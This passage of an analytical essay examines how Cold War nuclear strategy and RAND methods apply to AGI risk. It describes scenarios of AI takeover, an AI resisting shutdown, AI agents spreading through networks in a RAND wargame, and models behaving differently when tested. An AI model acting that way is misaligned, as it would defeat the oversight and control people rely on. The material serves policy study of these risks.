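# Cold War Nuclear Strategy as a Template for Thinking About AGI Risk

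## What did Cold War nuclear strategists do, and who now applies their methods to AGI?

Nuclear strategy is the theory of how states can threaten, limit and above all avoid the use of nuclear weapons. American civilians wrote many of its founding texts between 1946 and the mid-1960s, often at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. Since 2023, another group of analysts, again with RAND near its centre, has applied this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks and can act with some autonomy. In some of this work, they look further ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

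According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with Douglas Aircraft, to retain the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Wartime analysts had studied narrow military questions, usually with plenty of combat records. *RAND Corporation*, a history of its operations research, recounts how RAND's staff broadened that practice into systems analysis, which compares whole policy options by cost, performance and vulnerability under stated assumptions.

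Nuclear strategists had to rely mostly on assumptions because there was hardly any record to study. Two atomic bombs had fallen on cities, both in a country that was close to defeat and had no bomb of its own. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and the analysts' job was to help prevent one. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, says in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that some RAND staff turned down a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear blast before they could retire.

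### Four strategists

Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale in August 1945, turned from studying sea power to studying the bomb within days of Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, started from a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, that it was a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built in. Brodie answered that this is true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. A state that destroys its rival's cities in the morning and loses its own in the evening has gained very little by going first, and even as the victor it will suffer worse damage than any defeated nation in history. A good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, as is the attacker's mere belief that there is one. Brodie wrote that "the prediction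 is more important than the fact." He concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could hit back after an attack, and that the armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, must now chiefly avert them.

Brodie's argument is an example of deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an attack by threatening the attacker with more harm than the attack is worth. Strategists distinguish this from deterrence by denial, in which the attacker is discouraged because the attack is unlikely to succeed.

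Albert Wohlstetter, who led RAND's studies of how exposed American bomber bases were to surprise attack, thought Brodie's guarantee was far harder to provide than people supposed. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the belief, held by most commentators by the late 1950s, that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs in ten obsolete bombers, an attack would appeal only to a madman. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber, even if dispersed and in the strongest shelter, would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack. Deterrence depends on the force that remains after the enemy has struck. Someone must then decide to retaliate and transmit the order, and the aircraft must have enough fuel to reach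 their targets, get past the enemy's defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Before any attack, the whole system must run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without a disastrous accident. Wohlstetter complained that Western writers underestimated these difficulties because they imagined an enemy who would attack in the way that suited the West.

Thomas Schelling was an economist whose articles on bargaining led to an invitation to RAND for the summer of 1957. He worried that governments would stumble into nuclear war, whereas most deterrence theorists focused on deliberate attack. He thought such a war would be so destructive that governments were unlikely to choose it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could compound until two rational players attacked to protect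 themselves. This work led to the idea of stability. By a 1961 definition, mutual deterrence is more stable the harder it is for shocks such as "accidents, alarms, and mischief" to upset it.

Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces the idea of stability to the models of national income that Schelling had built as a young Keynesian economist, in which the economy returns to balance after a disturbance. Wohlstetter and others then applied the term to basing policies they had worked out years before. If Wilson is right, stability began as Schelling's way of modelling the nuclear problem, and anyone who wants to apply it to another technology has to show that the model fits there too.

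Schelling also wrote about using nuclear threats to get something from a rival, and this work is in tension with his work on stability. The historian Francis Gavin describes the tension in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*. Schelling advised rivals to accept that each could destroy the other and to limit their arsenals accordingly, but he also explained how to exploit fear and uncertainty. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo from Schelling advising that nuclear weapons, if used, would serve best as a signal of resolve. Paul Nitze, a senior official, objected that the Russians would mistake the signal for a full-scale attack and launch everything they had. The theory of stability also never fully described US policy. Gavin adds that American leaders were seldom comfortable with mutual vulnerability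 and kept buying weapons aimed at Soviet forces, partly to make their promises to protect allies believable.

Herman Kahn, also of RAND, was the strategist best known to the public. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings. Kahn complained that people treated nuclear war as either impossible or the end of everything, and so saw no point in asking how one might start, be fought, or stop. Kahn took up these questions in detail and included tables of projected deaths. The 1962 sequel, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, defended this work by arguing that such a war might be immoral and insane but could still happen, and that people who study the risks have a better chance of avoiding them. Kahn also wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable,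 persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. Kahn's most famous invention, the Doomsday Machine, was an imaginary device that would destroy the world automatically once an enemy crossed some line. It would be frightening, but it fails the requirement of control because nobody could call it off.

### Two missile forces

One example can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose two hostile states, East and West, have 100 missiles each, and neither government would accept 30 missiles hitting its cities for any gain.

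Suppose the missiles stand on open ground, ten to a base, so that a single incoming missile can wreck a whole base. East can now fire ten missiles, destroy all hundred of West's, and use its remaining ninety to dictate terms. That would be a successful first strike, an attack meant to disarm or cripple a rival before it can act. West could do the same to East. War could break out even if neither side is aggressive. In a quarrel over some island, each government knows that it wins by firing first and may lose everything by waiting, and that the other knows this too. Kahn called it "a very unstable situation", one that a minor crisis or accident could tip into war.

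The outcome changes if both sides put each missile in its own buried silo, with the silos so far apart that an incoming missile can destroy at most one, and succeeds only half the time. If East fires all hundred of its missiles, it destroys about fifty of West's and has none left. West still has about fifty, well over the thirty it needs. West therefore has a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. East has one as well, so the two states are in mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing the first attack. They also have crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. The basing has changed, but both forces are the same size as before. The silos deter by denial, since they make an attack less effective, and the surviving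 missiles deter by punishment, since they can be used to retaliate.

A cheaper way to save missiles that stand in the open is to launch them at the first sign of an attack. The United States did something like this with its bombers. By October 1957, Wilson recounts, the commander of the bomber force was placing up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. The following spring, the Soviet foreign minister warned that meteorites and flocks of birds on American radar screens might cause two air fleets to clash over the Arctic. A government whose force can survive an attack has time to check whether a radar warning is false.

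Arms-race stability means that neither side has much reason to build more weapons, because more would neither give it an advantage nor leave the other side exposed. The silo forces have crisis stability but not arms-race stability. If East builds up to a little over 180 missiles, it can aim two at most of West's silos and expect fewer than thirty to survive. West then has to build more in reply, and then East does too. If each side started with 400 missiles instead, East would need more than 1,500 to leave West with fewer than thirty survivors.

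A lower missile limit can make cheating on a treaty more dangerous. Under a limit of 100 missiles, a country that hides about eighty more can disarm the other side, while under a limit of 400 it has to hide over a thousand. Schelling argued more generally in *The strategy of conflict* that considering surprise attack can reverse the conclusions of ordinary disarmament thinking. Submarines that nobody can find would reduce the risks of both cheating and surprise attack, since extra missiles could not target them.

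The example also shows two motives for shooting first. East makes a preemptive attack if it launches because it believes West is about to launch. It makes a preventive attack if it is safe today but sees West building towards 200 missiles and strikes now to avoid facing them later. Exposed forces make preemption more likely. Prevention becomes tempting when the balance of power is about to shift, and an AGI race might shift it a long way.

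### Who carries the methods over

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative studies how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. The work now has its own centre, whose staff have run hundreds of "Day After" games, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Players in these games confront disruption from advanced AI, and in one series they act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. The papers draw openly on Cold War strategy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, applies nuclear-era game theory to a race between the United States and China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, examine what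 stabilised the superpower rivalry and propose that the United States prepare to ride out the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first.

The Air Force funded RAND in its early years. RAND now pays for its AGI work with its own income and gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, both of whom also fund AI safety research. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

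The boldest borrowing from Cold War strategy comes from outside RAND, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They cite Kahn and say that superintelligence calls for the same willingness to think about the unthinkable. Their plan follows Cold War policy closely. States would deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival bids for AI dominance, and they would control advanced AI chips as they controlled uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists.

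Scholars of international relations form a third group, and they agree on much less. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long, murky approach to AGI in which states misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself the danger because it makes companies and governments cut corners. James Fearon doubts that AGI will end mutual nuclear vulnerability. They all reason in terms of stability, miscalculation and first strikes, but they reach different conclusions.

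Few of these people claim to know when AGI will arrive. Mitre and Predd treat it as a technically credible possibility, because a government that wrongly assumed otherwise would be "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. They and the others had evidence to point to when they took up the subject. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some leading models, without their bioweapons safeguards, already beat experts on numerous virology tests, and that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. That same month, Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). By September 2025, Brundage was forecasting that AI would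 be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer by 2027.

Iskander Rehman applies nuclear theory to AGI in an essay published by the Modern War Institute, which he researched while at RAND. He argues that strategic studies has no other body of thought as rich on mutual vulnerability, escalation and technological surprise. Rehman also acknowledges that the comparison has limits. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected the radioactive debris on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington did not believe the test had happened. No comparable method exists for detecting a superintelligence, so a rival might develop one without anyone, including its own government, noticing for some time.

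### War between states and loss of control

Strategists apply the nuclear template to two separate dangers. One is that states will fight over AGI, fearing that it could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Hendrycks and colleagues, who call this a "strategic monopoly", suggest that AI might provide it by finding hidden submarines, tracking mobile missile launchers, or making missile defence work. Any of these would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. A state that expected this would have a motive for preventive attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the idea has respectable precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

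Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. The mere fear that a rival's AGI will soon be able to disarm a nuclear power could therefore bring on an attack, even if AGI could not really do so. Brodie also stressed belief in 1946, but he drew a more hopeful conclusion from it, that an attacker who merely expected retaliation would hold back. Another of his assumptions applies less well to AGI. He thought it inconceivable that the victim of an atomic attack would not know who had done it. Mueller points out that many likely attacks on an AGI project, such as hacking, sabotage or the assassination of scientists, might never be traced to anyone, which would make retaliation difficult.

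The other danger is the AI itself. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The two can occur together or separately, since people may catch a misaligned system and switch it off, or lose control without any AI rebelling. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, until switching it off would bring down the economy. They also describe two faster routes, in which someone deliberately releases a dangerous system, or AI systems that design their own successors advance faster than the safeguards.

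The nuclear template fits least well here. The missiles in the example stay in their silos until a government orders a launch, and deterrence theory is about governments, which have cities to lose and can understand a threat. The old precautions of locks, treaties and chains of command were also ways of controlling people. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman compares superintelligence with the Doomsday Machine and writes that even the latter involved "a rudimentary object", whereas a superintelligence might be an actor with a will of its own.

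Each danger still makes the other worse. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of losing control above ten per cent if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival. Other states would share that risk without having agreed to it, which gives them a reason to attack even a project they expect to fail.

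A remedy for one danger can also make the other worse. Suppose a state buries and disperses its AI data centres, as East and West did with their missiles, so that no rival can expect to destroy them in a surprise attack. That should calm relations between the states, but if the AI gets out of control, the people trying to stop it will have to deal with many well-protected sites.

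## Can systems analysis and gaming work on a technology nobody has yet measured?

Wohlstetter's pessimism about deterrence came from a study of air bases. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to base its bombers later in the decade. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) concluded that under the existing plan a Soviet attack would probably wreck most of the force on the ground. The study became a standard example of systems analysis, and it shows how much information the method requires at the start.

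### Where to put the bombers

The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 B-47 bombers by 1956, counting the reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the routes from American bases to the Soviet industrial heartland were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles long. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the bombers in the United States in peacetime and fly them to about seventy overseas bases when war began. Roughly half of these would be operating bases, where bombers would return after each strike and wait for the next.

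Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four other ways of running the force. The bombers could operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, with better defences than the Air Force had planned, or from overseas bases further back. They could also be based in the United States and refuel either in the air from tankers or during brief stops at overseas bases. The analysts added up what it would cost each system to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets while the Soviet Union was bombing the airfields.

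In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) examined the argument that bombers stationed abroad, nearer their targets, could fly over 2.5 times as many missions each month as the same bombers could from home. Using tankers to extend the bombers' range was also expensive. A tanker-supported B-47 system cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at the unrefuelled radius, and ten times as much at 5,200. Refuelling on the ground was far cheaper. A refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, and a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the industrial targets cost more than three times as much with tankers as with ground refuelling.

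The analysts then modelled a Soviet attack. A surprise strike with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on American bases. If the crews had enough warning to fly their aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 per cent. Crews overseas would seldom get that warning, because their bases were close to Soviet airfields and five-sixths of the bases lay within a hundred miles of the sea. On most bases, a single medium-sized bomb would destroy or badly damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft parked in the open. However, a bomber that stopped only for fuel would spend just two or three hours on a base near Soviet territory, so it would probably not be there when a Soviet raid came.

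The Air Force was surprised to learn that its own plan had less destructive power than any of the four alternatives. The bases that put its bombers in range of the Soviet Union also exposed them to Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers at home and using the overseas bases for fuel. They calculated that even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, a home-based force with the same budget would destroy targets faster, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defences and bombers that never took off. By the time the report came out in April 1954, the Air Force was already moving some of its medium bombers to this arrangement.

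Much of this rested on things people could measure. The Air Force knew where its bases were, how far each aircraft could fly and roughly what a tanker cost, and nuclear tests had shown what a bomb of a given yield does to a parked aeroplane. The analysts did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, how large they would be, or how many it would aim at the bombers, and they admitted to having "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956."

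They dealt with this by running the comparison at two levels of Soviet effort, 30 bombs with 200 aircraft and 120 bombs with 400 aircraft. Ground refuelling ranked first both times. The forward bases came second against the smaller attack, but against the larger one they cost as much as the tanker system. So the recommendation held at least within that range of Soviet stockpiles, but it depended on the Soviet Union attacking with aircraft. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, found that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

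### The numbers AGI lacks

An analyst repeating the study for AGI would need a counterpart for each of these inputs. A bomber's range would correspond to the tasks an AI system can carry out by itself and how long it can keep going. Base locations would correspond to the locations of the chips and of every copy of the model. The Soviet stockpile would correspond to a rival's progress, and radar warning to the time between the first sign of a dangerous system and the point at which nobody can stop it.

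Analysts can measure some of this. Developers test their models on hacking and biology, and a large data centre is hard to hide. An equivalent of bomb yield is much harder to find. If a government acquired Mitre's million expert programmers, analysts would have no blast table for estimating the damage these programmers would do to a rival's power grid or missile command. A good test score would not be enough, because the damage also depends on what the defenders do, and they may have AI too. Unlike the B-47s that Wohlstetter studied, an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, so even the measurements that analysts do have may mislead them.

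Analysts disagree about what they would be measuring. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential* that some people define AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task as well as a person, while others stress how fast it could then become superhuman. Some researchers try to put bounds on AGI's unmeasured capabilities. Fearon does this for its powers against nuclear forces, and a RAND study does it for its capacity to cause human extinction.

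Mitre and Predd took another approach in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They sorted the ways in which AGI could matter to a government, without estimating how likely or how large each one was. In the Senate testimony drawn from that paper, Mitre described the five problems as follows:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not answer in kind.
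- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by helping those who search for military forces more than those who hide them. Here the state that adopts the technology best may gain more than the one that invents it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to amateurs, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** AGI might have enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme case might resist people's attempts to turn it off.
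- **Instability.** The race for AGI might lead states to attack or arm because of what they believe about a rival's progress, whether or not they are right.

The list includes both dangers that strategists tend to confuse, the AI itself (the fourth problem) and war between states (the fifth). It also makes conflicts between remedies easier to see. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre said that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. For example, a government that hurries to get the wonder weapon first alarms its rivals and leaves its developers less time to check whether the system does what they intend. If it publishes its model so that no state can monopolise AGI, its rivals may be less alarmed, but amateurs also gain access to the malicious mentor.

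Mitre proposed the five problems as a rubric for judging the American defence strategy, and they work well as a checklist because a reader can reject a plan that ignores one of them. Choosing between two plans that each deal with four is harder, because the problems are not weighted. Wohlstetter could express almost everything in dollars and targets destroyed, but no common unit exists for comparing a bioterrorist attack with an AI that resists being switched off.

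### Choosing without odds

Well before RAND took up AGI, it had a method for problems like this, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty deep when the people making a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the possible futures are, or how to value the results. Their analyst starts with the policies, runs each one through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of futures, and looks for the conditions in which it fails badly. The analyst then revises the policy to cope with those conditions, often by adding signposts for when the government should change course. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none of them. A conventional analyst would instead settle the odds first and then pick the policy that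 does best on average.

One way to find such a policy is to compare regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the result of the best policy available for that future. In the invented example below, a government can race to build AGI first, hold back, or hedge by continuing to develop AI while spending heavily on testing, monitoring and ways to shut systems down. Results are scored from 0 to 100. The government's advisers give a 30 per cent chance that progress stalls, a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives soon and can be controlled, and a 20 per cent chance that it arrives soon and is misaligned.

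| Policy | Progress stalls | Controllable AGI | Misaligned AGI | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 70 |
| Hedge | 55 | 75 | 50 | 64 | 25 |
| Hold back | 40 | 20 | 70 | 36 | 80 |

Racing has the highest expected value, at 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 68. Its largest regret is 70 points, which occurs if AGI is misaligned, because racing then scores 0 and holding back scores 70. The largest regret for holding back is 80 points, which occurs if AGI is controllable, because holding back then scores 80 points less than racing. Hedging is not the best option in any future, but it is never more than 25 points behind the best, so a government that wants the smallest worst-case regret will hedge.

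The case for racing is also fragile. If the advisers raise the chance of misaligned AGI from 20 to 26 per cent and lower the chance of controllable AGI by the same amount, hedging also has the higher expected value, at 62.5 against 62. Few AI forecasters would claim to know that probability to within six points.

Worst-case regret has a serious fault too, because it ignores likelihood. Using it here would lead to hedging even if the chance of misaligned AGI were one in a billion. A larger problem is that someone has to make up the scores in the table for AGI. When RAND applied the method to the Colorado River's water supply, planners had a working model and about a century of flow records. Analysts using the method don't have to agree on the odds, but they still have to decide which futures to include and how each policy would fare in them.

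Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that officials should be ready to adapt their plans whether they expect much from AI or little. They point out that American officials could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those events might take. Following this advice doesn't require scores, but it does require a way to find out which plans are missing.

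### The Day After exercises

RAND uses games to look for the missing plans. Smith and colleagues think the US government is more likely to make AGI policy in response to crises than mainly in advance. The "Day After" exercises let people rehearse such a crisis. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months while an American company claims to have reached it already.

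The Robot Insurgency scenario deals with loss of control. RAND ran it four times starting in the spring of 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The players act as the Principals Committee, and a facilitator acts as national security adviser. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must advise the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

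The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a mistake about the culprit could be disastrous. The players therefore looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

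The players also found that they lacked the means to do much of what they wanted. In all four runs, they tried to shut down infected machines and noted that the government was poorly equipped to do so and would need help from the companies that make and operate them. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a channel for discussing rogue AI with Beijing, opened before any crisis. They also wanted ways to counterattack, ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

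A game like this is good at exposing gaps: if four groups all look for a shutdown plan and none has one, the plan is probably missing in reality too. However, the groups were not a cross-section of government. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve players and nobody who had served as a principal.

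The exercises cannot show how likely a robot insurgency is, or how a rogue AI would behave. The designers wrote the AI's moves beforehand instead of having someone play it, and some of the findings follow from what they wrote. Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be almost impossible, but that was because the scenario had already let the agents spread so far. It is also unsurprising that players worried about attribution in a turn that asked them who was to blame. The more informative finding is that their answers led to policies that could not be combined.

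RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) made a similar complaint about other people's war games. It said that some, even at the highest levels, ended with the Soviet Union devastating the United States and the United States still hitting back, a reassuring result. But these games assumed a fixed amount of warning, when a sensible attacker would have planned its routes to give as little as possible. Too often the simulated bombers flew straight into the defences the game was meant to exercise.

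By that standard, the Robot Insurgency is an easy test. The players learn the truth after a week, whereas an AI able to mount such an attack might also plant evidence against China. RAND could make the game harder by having a team play the AI and try to win, though the team would still be guessing at the AI's goals. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs the means to identify the attacker quickly. If those players made different decisions from the first four groups, RAND would have some evidence of the value of better attribution.

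### Hidden values and bad intelligence

Critics of RAND argued during the Cold War that its numbers made political choices look scientific. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green objected that the analysts' conclusions rested on assumptions about Soviet aims and American interests that no calculation had established. The basing study illustrates his objection. It counts dollars and bombers to compare ways of destroying Soviet industry. It does not consider whether the United States ought to destroy that industry, and it leaves the people living around the factories out of the comparison.

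In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, attacked the practice of giving numerical values to catastrophes. Once an analyst has put a figure on the death of a nation, the rest is arithmetic, and the moral judgement is hidden in the figure. The invented table is open to the same objection. It gives 0 to racing into misaligned AGI and 60 to racing when progress stalls, as though these outcomes differed about as much as a good year and a bad one. Someone who thinks human extinction incomparably worse might replace the 0 with −1,000, and no experiment could settle which number is right. That change lowers the expected value of racing from 68 to −132 and moves it from first to last among the policies.

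RAND's defenders could reply that the judgements were visible. In 1956, RAND described its work as a study of how best to spend whatever budget the government chose, and said it had nothing to contribute on how large the bomber force should be. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000) collects lectures from a RAND course that set out to show decision-makers the weaknesses and possible abuses of systems analysis, with the basing study as a case history. Someone who advises a president from experience alone also makes assumptions about Soviet aims and the value of lives, and these are harder to challenge because nobody has written them down. This is a good reply to Rapoport, provided that the people who use the table look at how the analyst filled it in, but a weaker one to Green, who also worried about questions the table left out.

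The missile gap raised a different problem because the intelligence itself was wrong. In the late 1950s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. In September 1961, the agencies used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. RAND had tried to guard against bad intelligence. In its 1956 report, it credited the Soviet Union with no more than the official estimates did, and usually with less, partly to avoid alarmism. It added that those estimates had understated Soviet progress in the past. The precaution was reasonable, but it offers little protection when official figures are too high by a factor of ten or more.

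A better defence is that much of RAND's advice did not depend on the high estimates of Soviet missiles. Its measures for protecting the bombers would have cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence, and warning and shelter are useful against twenty missiles as well as several hundred. Matching the imagined Soviet arsenal missile for missile would have been a far more expensive mistake. The backup systems and shutdown plans that the Robot Insurgency players asked for would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack. Belief in the missile gap ended once analysts could count launchers in satellite images. A government that overestimates a rival's AGI may take longer to discover its mistake, because much of what it would need to count is software.

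## Why study in detail how many people would survive an AI catastrophe?

Rapoport's complaint about putting figures on catastrophes fits Herman Kahn better than any other strategist. Kahn estimated the death tolls of imaginary wars so that governments could plan for smaller ones. In 2025, three RAND researchers took a similar approach to AI, working out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone and where it would probably fail.

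### Kahn's postwar states

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn printed a table with the title "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". It matches the number of Americans killed in a nuclear war with the time the economy would need to recover. Four of its seven rows are:

| Americans dead | Time to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
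| 160 million | 100 years |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so in the last row nearly nine in ten have died. The important word in the title is "distinguishable", because someone who thinks every nuclear war is the end of the world has no reason to prefer the first row to the last, or to spend money on reaching a better one. By the table's figures, a shelter programme that cut the deaths from 160 million to 80 million would also shorten the recovery by fifty years, though the war would still be the worst disaster in American history.

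Kahn took the idea of recovery partly from the Soviet experience in the Second World War. John Wohlstetter's compendium of Kahn's writings recounts that the Germans destroyed most of the Soviet armed forces and occupied land that held 40 per cent of the country's people and industry. The Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth and rebuilt in six years. Kahn also pictured the United States as two countries, an A country made up of the largest cities and a B country made up of everything else. He thought the B country could survive without the A country and could rebuild it in about ten years. In the RAND paper *Economic Recovery*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of privation after a nuclear attack but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

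That record is a poor guide to the lower rows of the table. The Soviet Union suffered its losses over years, and it still had a government, factories beyond the Urals and allies who sent supplies. In its 1979 study *The Effects of Nuclear War*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But they would have to organise themselves, and more rural people than urban people would survive, so the country would be short of some key industrial skills. Kahn's B country would need those skills to rebuild the cities.

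Kahn knew his figures were uncertain. He admitted in the preface that numbers can make estimates look very certain, and offered words like "could" and "might" to correct for this. He used numbers anyway because he thought they were the only accurate way to communicate even a hunch. The order of the rows is much easier to defend than the number of years in each, and it is enough to show that saving lives is worthwhile.

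### Does planning for survival make war likelier?

Herman Kahn appalled many readers. One critic asked in outrage whether he really existed, as the New York Review of Books recalled five years later. The serious objection behind the outrage was that a president who expects the country to recover in ten years may take risks that a president who expects the end of everything would refuse. A rival may also see a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike, since an attacker needs shelters to survive the retaliation.

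Kahn argued in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to discuss an evil can prolong it. His example was the forced prostitution of girls in Victorian England, which he thought lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people would not talk about it. A nuclear war might also begin by accident or miscalculation, whether or not anyone had thought about it beforehand, and without shelters, people would die who could have survived.

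Kahn studied how many people would survive a nuclear war, and he still wanted nuclear powers to be so afraid of an accidental war that they would accept high costs and weaker forces to prevent one. He also warned against frightening an enemy so badly that it came to prefer "a fearful end" to endless fear.

However, another part of Kahn's theory gives the critics some support. Kahn wanted the United States to be able to deter extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe, as well as attacks on itself. To do this it had to threaten to start a nuclear war, and few people will believe that threat from a government that expects nobody to survive. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lists long-term recuperation among the risks that might cause leaders to weigh whether to go to war. So the estimates of survival were partly meant to make threats of war more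 usable, which is what the critics feared. Kahn's answer is a convincing case for preparing for a war that nobody wants, but it is less convincing when the same preparations support a threat to start one.

### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

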